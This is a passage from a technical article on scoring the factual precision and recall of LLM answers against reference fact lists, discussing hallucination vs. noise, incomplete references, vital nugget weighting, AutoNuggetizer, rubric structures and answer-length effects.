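False positives made up 39.0% of the facts in the system's answers, but only 22% of these false positives, or 8.7% of all facts, had no support in any retrieved passage. The answers averaged 12 facts, of which the reference supported about seven. Of the other five, only about one also lacked support in the retrieved passages. Reporting 39.0% as the hallucination rate would overstate RAGChecker's figure of 8.7% more than fourfold.

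Ru and colleagues' results for all eight systems show that total false positives are a poor guide to hallucination. The last column divides hallucination by all false positives. E5-Mistral is a search method that compares numerical representations of texts.

| Search method and model | Precision | Relevant noise | Irrelevant noise | Hallucination | Share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
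| BM25, GPT-4 | 61.0 | 26.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 22% |
| BM25, Llama 3 8B | 52.1 | 31.3 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 20% |
| BM25, Llama 3 70B | 59.1 | 30.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 12% |
| BM25, Mixtral 8x7B | 52.5 | 34.3 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 13% |
| E5-Mistral, GPT-4 | 62.0 | 28.9 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 15% |
| E5-Mistral, Llama 3 8B | 53.8 | 33.5 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 14% |
| E5-Mistral, Llama 3 70B | 60.6 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 8% |
| E5-Mistral, Mixtral 8x7B | 53.1 | 36.5 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 9% |

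With BM25, GPT-4's precision was 8.5 points higher than Mixtral's, but its hallucination rate was also higher (8.7% against 6.2%). Ranking the two models by false positives would therefore put them in the wrong order for anyone worried about unsupported material.

Better search raised GPT-4's precision by only one point, but its hallucination fell by about a third and its relevant noise rose. Both measures moved in the same directions for the other three models. A developer who looked only at precision would have missed most of the effect. The mix of false positives also varies by subject. With BM25, hallucinations made up a third of GPT-4's false positives on finance questions and a tenth on biomedical ones.

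#### Noise can be true

Ru and colleagues call the facts in all three groups "incorrect", but their method checks only whether a passage contains a fact, not whether the fact is true. A true fact that the reference omits counts as noise if it came from a passage and as a hallucination if it came from the model's training, so Ulm could end up in any of the three groups.

Ragas has adopted the noise measure, and its *Noise Sensitivity* documentation gives an example in which the question is what the Life Insurance Corporation of India is known for. The answer has three facts, one of which is that the company contributes to the country's financial stability. A retrieved document states this, but the reference doesn't mention it, so the documentation labels it incorrect and the noise score is 1/3.

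In the sample output in LlamaIndex's *RAGChecker*, a guide to running the tool, a third of the answer's facts are also unsupported by the reference. Both noise scores are zero there, and hallucination is 33.3%. The two answers have the same precision, but the first suggests that the reference is missing facts, while the second suggests that the model added facts that weren't in its documents.

The references in Ru and colleagues' benchmark probably contributed to the noise. For seven of the ten domains, GPT-4 expanded short human-marked answers into longer ones, using the passages where people had found those answers. Ru and colleagues then discarded any reference with a fact that the passages didn't support. This keeps invented facts out of the references but doesn't add true facts from other passages, so a system that retrieves those passages and uses them well is scored as noisier. Consistent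 with this, when Ru and colleagues told the models to make fuller use of the documents, the answers covered more of the retrieved reference facts (63.7%, up from 59.2%), but noise rose from 35.4% to 38.1%. Some of the extra noise may have been useful information.

The method also treats contradicted and unsupported facts alike, which Ru and colleagues list as a limitation. *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) uses RAGChecker's scores and describes precision as the correctness of the answer, which is accurate only if the references are complete.

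Even facts with no support in any document are often true. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) checked the facts in financial answers from 18 AI agents. There were no reference answers, so a judge first looked for each fact in the record of what the agent had retrieved and calculated, then checked the facts against other evidence. If they had counted every fact without support in the record as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of the flagged facts would have been false alarms.

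The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. For GPT-6 Astra, 14.78% of facts were true but missing from the record, and 0.9% of answers contained a hallucination by the stricter definition. That definition counts a fact as a hallucination if it is both missing from the record and refuted by other evidence. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash running in a program called Pi, the figures were 1.48% and 41.7%.

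### Remedies for an incomplete reference

#### Write a fuller reference

The most direct remedy is to add the missing facts to the reference. This takes expert time, and each added fact can go out of date, like the Mexican tax figure. It also lowers recall. Suppose a reference has 10 facts, and an answer states 8 of them plus 4 true facts that the reference omits. Precision is 8/12 and recall is 8/10. If the evaluator adds 10 secondary facts to the reference, including those 4, precision rises to 12/12 but recall falls to 12/20, and F1 only rises from 0.73 to 0.75.

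The evaluator can avoid this by keeping the secondary facts on a separate list that counts for precision but not for recall. The answer then has a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. The evaluator can build the list with little effort by collecting unsupported facts from the systems' answers, having a person check them, and adding the true and relevant ones. These facts should come from every system in the comparison, or the list will favour the systems that contributed to it.

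No reference list will ever be complete. *PaperTrail* (2026) compares extracted claims with existing lists from scientific papers. It describes its measured precision as probably too low because those lists are incomplete, and treats recall as the more realistic figure. Relying on recall is sensible when the reference is known to omit many facts, but recall doesn't measure whether an answer contains invented facts.

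#### Use several references

Different experts include different facts, so several references together will omit fewer facts than a single reference. The evaluator can score the answer against each reference and keep the best result, or merge the references into one list.

*ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a competition in checking claims about the climate, also scores retrieved scientific abstracts that nobody has labelled. It compares the facts in each one with those in every labelled abstract for the claim and keeps the closest match. The final score includes a second component that doesn't depend on this match, because even several references may omit good evidence.

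Keeping the best match penalises answers that combine facts from different references. If one reference has facts 1 to 4 and another has facts 3 to 6, an answer with facts 1, 2, 5 and 6 has a precision of 2/4 against either. Merging the references raises its precision to 4/4 but also increases the denominator for recall, and the evaluator has to resolve any conflicts between the references. Keeping the best match also makes questions with more references easier, since another reference can raise the score but never lower it.

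#### Leave neutral facts out, or check them again

The remaining remedies keep the reference as it is and change the formula. Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterVLG*, use both to score descriptions of disaster photographs. The judge labels each fact in a description as matched, contradicted or not in the reference. A second judge looks at the photograph and decides whether it supports the facts that are not in the reference. Let $m$ be the number of matched facts, $x$ the number contradicted, $u$ the number that only the second check supports, and $n$ the total. Then

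$$P_{\text{strict}} = \frac{m}{n} \qquad P_{\text{lenient}} = \frac{m}{m + x} \qquad P_{\text{second check}} = \frac{m + u}{n}$$

Suppose an answer has 12 facts. The reference supports 7, contradicts 1 and doesn't mention the other 4, of which 3 are true and 1 is invented. A second answer has the same 12 facts plus 8 more that are invented.

| | Strict | Lenient | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
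| First answer | 7/12 = 0.58 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| With 8 more invented facts | 7/20 = 0.35 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

The lenient formula is the easiest remedy to apply, because it needs only the judge's existing labels. It stops penalising true additions, but it also stops penalising invented claims that the reference doesn't address, so the second answer's score doesn't fall.

Lenient precision is undefined for an answer with no matched or contradicted facts, and Diba and colleagues leave such answers out of the average. A description containing only unrelated inventions would therefore not lower a system's lenient precision. *K-QA* (2024), a medical benchmark, has a similar gap because its "hallucination rate" counts only contradictions with the reference.

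*JuryProbe* (2026) measured this risk with 300 correct claims and 300 corrupted ones whose false material was absent from the reference but didn't conflict with it. Judges checking for consistency with the reference accepted all 300 correct claims and 42 of the corrupted ones. The lenient formula depends on the same distinction between conflict and absence, so it can miss such false additions even when the judge applies the labels perfectly.

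Of these remedies, only a second check against documents or the web can distinguish the Ulm claim from the train claim without a person first adding Ulm to a list. This takes more work, but the judge only has to check facts that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. At the rates in Ru and colleagues' table, an answer with 12 facts would contain at most about five of these.

The second check also makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' judge agreed with financial experts on about 92% of the facts at each stage, as often as the experts agreed with one another. Other checkers do worse. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two people checked a sample of VeriScore's web-based labels. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*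 (2026) reports an audit of 606 cases in which an automatic checker had refuted a claim. The auditors separated real hallucinations from the checker's errors and from mismatches between versions of the guidelines. They also found 50 cases in which the claim was correct according to an outside source and nothing in the checker's documents directly contradicted it.

These results suggest that a second check is more reliable when it finds support for a fact than when it doesn't. A fact that fails both checks may still be true, so Diba and colleagues describe the share of such facts as a proxy for unsupported content, "not a verified hallucination rate". Support can also be misleading, because if the retrieved documents are wrong, a check against them will confirm the error.

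A second check also credits the fact about the violin, because it is true. To penalise irrelevant facts, the evaluator has to ask the judge separately whether each confirmed fact helps answer the question. The earlier audit of relevance labels showed that judges discard many facts that people consider relevant, so relevance is better reported as a separate figure than used to remove facts from the count.

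### The case for the strict rule

Some evaluators deliberately penalise every fact the reference doesn't support, even if it is true. Ru and colleagues describe a perfect system as one that includes everything in its passages that belongs in the reference answer and ignores the rest. A person who asks where Einstein was born doesn't want to read about his violin, and a rule that excused every true statement would let systems go off topic without penalty.

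The strict rule is also easier to apply consistently. The judge needs only the answer and the reference, so the score doesn't change with web search results. The judge prompt in *EmbGen* (2026) requires the reference to support every checkable claim and forbids outside knowledge. An invented fact therefore lowers the answer's precision even if nobody can prove it false.

Counting every added fact as a false positive discourages digression, but it discourages useful detail just as much unless the reference contains everything worth including. If the question is where Einstein was born and the reference says only "Germany", "Ulm" is a better answer, but the rule penalizes it as much as an irrelevant detail about a violin or a train. Tuning a system to this score will train it to omit whatever the reference omits. A relevance label measures digression directly.

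Some applications require answers to stay within a text, and Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right goal for summaries and for systems that answer from documents. In those cases, the text is the document the system received, not the reference answer. RAGChecker's faithfulness score directly measures how well answers stay within that document. GPT-4 with BM25 scored 87.9% for faithfulness and 61.0% for precision.

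The strict rule works best when experts wrote the reference to include everything a good answer should contain, as with a fixed list of safety instructions. It can also be useful for comparing versions of one system on the same questions, as long as the evaluator reads a sample of the false positives to see whether their mix has changed. For open questions with short references, the second check is worth the extra work. Telling the judge not to penalise "additional correct information", as *WinSyn* (2026) does, can't replace that check. WinSyn uses the instruction for a completeness score, which additions don't affect. In a precision score, the judge would have to decide from memory which additions were correct.

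The name of the score should match the rule the evaluator chooses. A hallucination rate should include only unsupported facts that are false or have no basis in anything the model was given, and the evaluator should state which of those two tests they used.

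## Missing facts and how much each one matters

Plain recall gives every missing fact the same weight. Suppose the question is "What is Marie Curie known for?" and the reference has four facts: she discovered radium, she discovered polonium, she won two Nobel Prizes, and she was born in Warsaw. An answer that leaves out only Warsaw has a recall of 3/4. So does an answer that leaves out only radium, one of the main things she is known for. To score these answers differently, the evaluator has to decide how much each reference fact matters.

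### Vital and okay facts

The NIST pilot that introduced nuggets in 2003 already made this distinction. Voorhees explains that the assessor listed the nuggets for a question and marked some of them as *vital*, meaning that a good definition had to contain them. Later papers call the others *okay*, meaning worthwhile but not essential. The assessor then read each system's response and marked which nuggets it contained, counting repeats only once.

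An okay nugget was meant to neither raise nor lower the score. Only vital nuggets count towards recall, so leaving out an okay nugget costs nothing. Both kinds add 100 characters to the length allowance that stands in for precision, so including an okay nugget doesn't count as padding. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, set out the official TREC formula. Let $v$ and $k$ be the numbers of vital and okay nuggets in the response, $V$ the number of vital nuggets on the assessor's list, and $L$ the length of the response in characters, without spaces. Then

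$$\text{Recall} = \frac{v}{V} \qquad \text{Allowance} = 100\,(v + k)$$

$$\text{Precision} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L \le \text{Allowance} \\ \text{Allowance}/L & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The final score is F-beta, with β = 5 in 2003 and β = 3 in the next two years.

Voorhees gives an example for the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?". The assessor listed three vital nuggets (actor, accident, and treatment or therapy) and three non-vital ones, such as having written an autobiography. One response contained two vital nuggets and one non-vital nugget, so its recall was 2/3 and its length allowance was 300 characters. The response was about 170 characters long, which is within the allowance, so its precision was 1 and its overall score was 0.68.

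If the same three nuggets had been spread over 600 characters, precision would have been 0.5, but the score would still have been 0.66. With β = 1, the score would have dropped from 0.80 to 0.57. The 2003 score therefore mostly measures vital recall. Voorhees calls β = 5 arbitrary, but chose a high value because the assessors cared most about content and length is a crude measure of precision. At lower values of β, a system whose responses averaged 165 characters overtook the winner, whose responses averaged 936.

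A bigger problem is that many questions have very few vital nuggets. Lin and Demner-Fushman cite a 2005 question about the F16 fighter aircraft. Its only vital nugget was "First F16s built in 1974", so a response without that date scored zero whatever else it contained. The median score was zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005.

People also disagree about which nuggets are vital. Lin and Demner-Fushman asked nine more people to label the same nuggets and combined their votes with the official labels. A nugget's weight is the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest such count among the nuggets for that question. Recall is the total weight of the nuggets in the response divided by the total weight of all nuggets for the question.

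Suppose a question has two nuggets. All ten assessors call the first one vital, but only five call the second one vital. The weights are 1 and 0.5, so a response with only the second nugget has a recall of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. With a single assessor, its recall would be either 1/2 or 0, depending on whether that assessor called the second nugget vital.

With all ten people's votes, the number of questions with a median of zero fell to 17, 23 and 27 in the three years. Some of this improvement is automatic, because any nugget with at least one vote now earns credit. The system rankings also agreed better with rankings based on each person's own labels, but adding more people after the second made no statistically significant difference. Two people are therefore probably enough to label a reference list for ranking systems.

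### AutoNuggetizer

In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) use the language model GPT-4o for the whole process. Their method, AutoNuggetizer, builds its list of facts from retrieved documents because there is no reference answer.

1. UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade relevance, picks out the passages that are at least related to the question. A person can also do this.
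2. GPT-4o starts with an empty list of nuggets and updates it as it works through the passages. Each nugget has 1 to 12 words. The list can have at most 30 nuggets, with the most important first.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay, and the method keeps the top 20.
4. GPT-4o reads the answer under test and labels each nugget "support", "partial support" or "not support". It handles up to ten nuggets at a time.

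An evaluator who has a reference answer can skip the first two steps and label the facts already on the reference's list.

The method has two scores, and both give no credit for partial support:

$$\text{All Strict} = \frac{\text{supported nuggets}}{\text{all nuggets}} \qquad \text{Vital Strict} = \frac{\text{supported vital nuggets}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

Vital Strict is the main score. Both are forms of recall, so an answer loses nothing for adding false statements.

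One of the test questions was "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". Pradeep and colleagues show GPT-4o's decisions on five of the nuggets for one answer:

| Nugget (paraphrased) | Importance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The rulers took people captive and sold them to Europeans | vital | support |
| They went to war to take more captives | vital | not support |
| They traded captives for firearms | vital | partial support |
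| The trade could not have reached its scale without them | vital | support |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | okay | partial support |

On these five alone, Vital Strict is 2/4 and All Strict is 2/5. But the decision about firearms looks wrong. According to the full answer, which appears in an earlier report, *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024), the rulers received "gold, guns, and other goods" and exchanged captives for European goods, often weapons. Counting that nugget as fully supported would raise Vital Strict to 3/4.

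The earlier report also prints the full list of 15 nuggets, nine of them vital. Two of the vital nuggets, "African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves" and "African rulers captured slaves from raids and wars", are nearly the same, even though the prompt told GPT-4o to avoid redundancy. An answer that doesn't mention war therefore loses 2/9 of its vital recall for one omission. A human assessor's list for the same question also mentions the sale of war captives, but only as an okay nugget.

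### How well it agrees with people

Pradeep and colleagues tested AutoNuggetizer at TREC 2024, in a track for systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them. The organisers took 301 questions from Bing's search logs, choosing ones that need several facts to answer, and limited answers to 400 words. AutoNuggetizer can score every answer to all 301 questions, but NIST's assessors had time to judge only 45 sets of answers on 56 questions.

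For 36 of those questions, the assessors edited a list of nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20, they wrote the list themselves, which took about two and a half hours each. In both cases they then checked the answers without seeing GPT-4o's decisions.

The comparison uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.8 means the rankings agree on 90% of pairs.

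When whole systems were ranked by Vital Strict, τ between the automatic and assessors' rankings was 0.887 on the 36 questions with edited lists and 0.727 on the 20 questions with lists written from scratch. Having fewer questions explains some of the drop, since τ was 0.826 on a set of 20 questions with edited lists. Assessors editing a draft may also have stayed close to GPT-4o's choices, which would inflate the higher figure.

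Agreement on single questions was much lower. The average τ was between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the score and the type of list, so the rankings put only about 68% to 77% of pairs in the same order. AutoNuggetizer can therefore help compare systems over many questions, but its scores are weak evidence about which of two answers to the same question is better. Pradeep and colleagues consider it inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

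Even the agreement on whole systems may be less impressive than it looks, because very weak systems are easy to rank. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of manual and automatic assessment with 75 systems. The τ was 0.89 for all 75 but only 0.51 for the top 20, which developers most need to tell apart.

Agreement on single questions improved when people chose the nuggets and GPT-4o only checked the answers. On the questions with edited lists, the average τ for Vital Strict rose from 0.490 to 0.662. This is another reason to have a person check the reference list before it is frozen.

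In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) goes further and argues that people should decide what matters before they see any suggestion from a model. In Dietz's prototype, a person highlights important passages or writes notes, and the model only rewrites these as clear nuggets and looks for them in the answers. The person sorts the nuggets into "must have", "should have" and "avoid", the last for wrong or off-topic statements that should lower the score. The paper describes the tool but doesn't measure whether its lists are better.

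#### Are models stricter than people?

Pradeep and colleagues conclude that models are stricter than people about whether an answer contains a nugget. The table shows how often people and models used each label on the same nuggets and answers.

| Who checked the answers | Support | Partial support | Not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, edited lists | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o, edited lists | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
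| People, lists from scratch | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o, lists from scratch | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

GPT-4o marked fewer nuggets as fully supported than people did, but it also rejected fewer. The main difference is that it used the partial label about three to five times as often. With half credit for partial support, the gap between people and GPT-4o shrinks from eight or nine percentage points to about two. Much of GPT-4o's strictness therefore comes from a scoring rule that gives partial support no credit. A different prompt or a newer model could also change the result, as Pradeep and colleagues acknowledge about their own set-up.

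GPT-4o labelled 72.5% of its nuggets vital across all 301 questions, while about 60% of the nuggets on the assessors' lists were vital. If nearly three quarters of the facts are vital, vital recall won't differ much from plain recall. An evaluator who uses a model to label facts could cap the number labelled vital.

### Weighting facts by relevance and salience

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use numerical weights instead of two labels. A judge rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for *relevance*, how directly it helps to answer the question, and for *salience*, how central it is to the topic. The weight combines the two ratings after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1:

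$$w = a\,\frac{\text{relevance} - 1}{4} + b\,\frac{\text{salience} - 1}{4}$$

$$\text{Weighted recall} = \frac{\text{total weight of the reference facts that the answer states}}{\text{total weight of all the reference facts}}$$

The evaluator chooses $a$ and $b$. With both set to 1, the Marie Curie reference might look like this:

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
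| She discovered radium | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| She discovered polonium | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| She was born in Warsaw | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

The weights add up to 5.50. An answer that leaves out Warsaw has a weighted recall of 5.25/5.50, or 0.95, and one that leaves out radium has 3.50/5.50, or 0.64. Plain recall is 0.75 for both.

The weighted score still depends on how finely the judge splits the text. As two facts, the two discoveries have a combined weight of 3.75, but as a single fact with ratings of 5 and 5, they would have a weight of 2.00. The two ratings also overlap. The paper defines salience as importance to the topic, but in the prompt it means the sentence's importance for answering the question, which is close to relevance.

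Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three datasets. They built each reference list from retrieved documents and measured precision by checking the answers' facts against the same documents. LongFact covers 38 topics, and LongForm contains prompts that a model wrote to fit existing documents. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| Dataset | Prompts | Reference facts per prompt | Precision | Recall |
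|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from FActScore | 183 | 11.4 | 6.3–14.1% | 3.0–10.9% |
| LongFact | 200 | 7.4 | 28.6–38.6% | 30.3–44.4% |
| LongForm | 200 | 10.2 | 20.1–33.4% | 4.4–8.5% |

These figures are for unweighted recall. Jafari and colleagues define weighted recall but use the weights in their experiments only to rank the reference facts. They found that models were better at covering the few most important facts than the whole list. They also conclude that models have much higher precision than recall. The table supports this for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

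The low scores probably reflect the reference lists as much as the models. In the original FActScore study, human checkers gave ChatGPT's biographies of the same people a score of 58.3%. The best precision here is 14.1%, from the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini is unlikely to be only a quarter as accurate as ChatGPT, so the retrieved passages probably lacked much of the evidence.

The lists may also contain facts that a good answer could omit. The extraction prompt asks for facts that offer "new insights or something unusual about the topic", which an ordinary biography might leave out. A recall of 10.9% therefore doesn't mean the biography lacked 89% of what a reader would need. The experiments don't compare the scores with people's ratings, so they don't show whether the weights match what readers consider important.

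### Do the scores detect a missing key fact?

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested this directly. In one of their examples, the question is how many planets the solar system has. A long answer that names all the planets but never gives the number eight still scores well on plain precision and recall, and so does a long answer that wrongly says nine.

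GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions. Wanner and colleagues then had it write two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important information and one with that information made false. They scored all three versions with AutoNuggetizer's All Strict score and with a variant that counted only vital nuggets.

| Type of question | Recall over | Original | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
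|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | all nuggets | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Single answer | vital nuggets | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Open-ended | all nuggets | 24.4% | 18.6% | 23.2% |
| Open-ended | vital nuggets | 40.9% | 29.9% | 37.9% |

On questions with a single answer, removing the key information cut vital recall by almost half and ordinary recall by about a third. On open-ended questions, such as requests for biographies, vital recall fell by 27% of its value and ordinary recall by 24%, so the labels made little difference.

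The test probably makes ordinary recall look more sensitive than it is, because the removals took out more than one fact and so lowered recall more than removing only the key fact would have. The average number of facts in an answer fell from 22.4 to 16.9 on single-answer questions and from 29.0 to 20.0 on open-ended ones. In one example, about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the altered answer loses its whole first sentence.

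The falsified answers may also still contain the facts they were meant to change. In the Geronimo example, "Apache tribe" becomes "Sioux tribe", but the same sentence still places him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache, so a judge could give credit for the correct fact.

Precision can't detect the removal of key information. On single-answer questions, FActScore's precision was 82.6% for the original answers and 82.8% for those without it, because the remaining statements were just as accurate. Restricting precision to vital facts doesn't help either (72.8% against 72.2%).

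Wanner and colleagues also tried simply flagging any answer that missed a vital nugget. On single-answer questions, this flagged 68% of the answers without the key information, but also 54% of the original answers. On open-ended questions, it flagged 91% and 87%, respectively. Open-ended questions had an average of about ten vital nuggets, compared with three for single-answer questions, so there were more chances to miss one. Flagging nearly every answer to open-ended questions is of little use, even though some of the originals may really have been incomplete.

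These results support vital labels most strongly for questions that have a definite answer. A biography has no agreed order of importance for someone's occupation, birthplace and achievements. Wanner and colleagues considered weighting facts by rank, but left the weights open because they depend on what users want and perhaps on the topic. The same uncertainty applies to $a$ and $b$ in Jafari and colleagues' formula.

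### Order, groups and open-ended lists

Labels and weights still treat each fact as something an answer should include, regardless of the other facts. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, object that this doesn't suit many good answers. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, two answers can name different dishes and be equally good. If someone asks how an everyday object reached its modern form, an answer can list every stage correctly but in the wrong order.

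The GAMUT benchmark has 1,813 questions that a person wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view. For each question, a language model and human annotators use five types of item to describe what a good answer contains. Fixed rules then turn the items into simple checks for the judge.

| Type of item | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | What the dish is | One check |
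| Strict list | The dish's core ingredients | One for each item |
| Flexible list | Dishes that use an ingredient | At least a set number of the options, plus extra credit for naming more |
| Process | How an object reached its modern form | One for each step, plus checks on the order |
| Relationship | How one option compares with another | One for the related thing and one for each aspect of the comparison |

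Each check belongs to one of three tiers. *Answer-Critical* covers what a correct answer must contain, *Valuable* covers what clearly improves it, and *Context* covers background. The judge decides whether the answer meets each check, partially meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ are the numbers of these four verdicts, the score for a tier is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

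The final score weights the three tiers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If an answer meets nine of ten checks in a tier and misses the tenth, it scores 0.90 for that tier. If it contradicts the tenth instead, it scores (9 − 2)/(9 + 2), or 0.64. A contradiction therefore lowers the tier score more than three times as much as an omission. In the earlier example of a reference with ten facts, replacing a correct fact with a wrong one lowered F1 only about twice as much as leaving it out.

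The flexible list differs most from a flat list of facts. Suppose a question has seven acceptable dishes and the annotators decide that a good answer should name at least two. GAMUT's rules produce one Answer-Critical check for naming two and seven Valuable checks, one for each dish. An answer with two dishes has a recall of 2/7, or 0.29, on a flat list. Under GAMUT, it scores 1 in the top tier and 2/7 in the next. With no Context checks, those tiers have relative weights of two thirds and one third, so the total is 0.76. Naming a dish that isn't on the list doesn't change the GAMUT score, but it is a false positive in a fact count.

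The order check ignores missing steps and passes if the steps in the answer are in the right order, so an answer with only one step always passes. The separate checks for each step therefore have to penalise missing steps.

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 58.7%. It missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%, so most of its errors were omissions. It made some of them because it didn't recognise what was in the picture. When the questions named the subject and had no picture, its score rose to 73.7%.

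#### Is the extra structure worth it?

Chen and colleagues say a flat list would be wrong for 98% of their questions, because that many have at least one item beyond simple knowledge. But this figure includes strict lists, which could go on a flat list unchanged because each item becomes one check. Stronger evidence against a flat list is that 86% of the questions have a flexible list and 17% have a process. These shares also reflect the benchmark designers' choice to look for open-ended questions with long answers. Questions with short, definite answers would need much less structure.

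The GAMUT experiments don't compare its scores with those from a flat list of the same facts, so they don't show how much the structure changes the results. GAMUT ranks newer and larger models above older and smaller ones, but a flat list might do the same.

The scores are fairly consistent between judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models in the same order, with scores within 1.8 points of each other. But because every judge used the same checks, this agreement doesn't rule out an advantage for Gemini, which also drafted the questions and the checks. People revised the drafts, but the final checks may still favour facts that Gemini tends to mention.

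Li and colleagues allow for alternatives more simply. Each nugget in DoGMaTiQ is a question with one or more answers and a rule. The rule is "AND" if a report must give all the answers and "OR" if one is enough. For the height of the Statue of Liberty, "305 feet" and "93 meters" are both acceptable, so the rule is "OR". This handles equivalent answers and complete sets, but it can't require two dishes out of seven or check the order of steps.

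An evaluator who counts facts can use GAMUT's flexible list without adopting the rest of GAMUT. For recall, the evaluator puts "names at least two of these seven dishes" on the reference list as a single vital fact. For precision, the evaluator puts all seven dishes on the separate list of acceptable facts described earlier, so naming any of them isn't an error. An answer that names two of the dishes then gets the same full credit for that part of the question as one that names five. If broader coverage deserves a higher score, the evaluator can add "names at least five" as an okay fact with a smaller weight.

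## How length, padding and knowledge of the reference change scores

An answer's score depends partly on its length. Suppose a reference has 20 facts and a system can give a short, medium or long answer.

| Answer | Facts in the answer | Matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe fact | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 15 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Long | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

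The shortest answer has perfect precision but contains almost none of the reference's facts. The longest covers nearly the whole reference, but more than half of its facts are unsupported. F1 is highest for the medium answer, while F-beta with β = 2 is highest for the long one (0.75 against 0.63).

F1 also rewards guessing. Let $m$ be the number of matches, $n$ the number of facts in the answer and $N$ the number in the reference, so that F1 is $2m/(n + N)$. If the system adds a fact that has a probability $q$ of matching something new in the reference, the expected F1 becomes $2(m + q)/(n + N + 1)$. This is an improvement whenever

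$$q > \frac{m}{n + N} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

For the medium answer, the threshold is 12/35, or 0.34, so the system gains on average by adding a fact that is nearly twice as likely to be unsupported as supported. With β = 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.60, so an evaluator can discourage guessing by using a β below 1.

### What happens when models write more

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 to 500 words. They checked each fact against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia didn't support it. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

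Zhao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o states its most reliable facts first and less certain ones later. Its precision dropped more when it kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. Early mistakes were not the main cause of the drop. When the researchers made the first sentence of each biography false, the precision of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the precision of later sentences did not fall.

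Precision falls much faster against a fixed reference, because the reference doesn't grow with the answer. If an answer has 60 distinct facts and the reference has 20 of similar size, precision can't exceed about 0.33, even if all 60 are true. Such length gaps are common. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the experts' reference answers average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Much of the extra text was background and citation detail that the questions didn't require, and a strict fact count would treat most of it as false positives. Longer answers tended to be more accurate on that benchmark, but GPT-5.5 came second with only about 990 words, so the link probably reflects the models' ability more than the length of their answers.

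The instructions given to a system can also change its score. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, had one model answer the same 50 questions from the same documents under three instructions. The documents supported 82% of the facts in one-sentence answers, 86% in answers with no length specified, and 64% in answers requested in detail. After a statistical adjustment for length, the order reversed, and the detailed answers scored highest.

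Levy and colleagues take this to mean that the detailed answers were better grounded for the amount they covered. That conclusion is weak because the instructions largely determined the length (40, 62 and 249 tokens on average), so there were probably few detailed and one-sentence answers of similar length to compare. It is safer to give every system the same length limit and report the average number of facts beside the scores.

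### Replacing the reference with a target count

Some evaluators want to penalise short answers but have no reference. SAFE, the 2024 fact-checking method mentioned earlier, checks facts with Google searches, so it can't count missing ones. Its score, F1@K, replaces the reference with a target number of facts, K. Precision is calculated as in FActScore. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, give the formula for recall, where $S$ is the number of supported facts:

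$$\text{Recall}_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\ 1\right)$$

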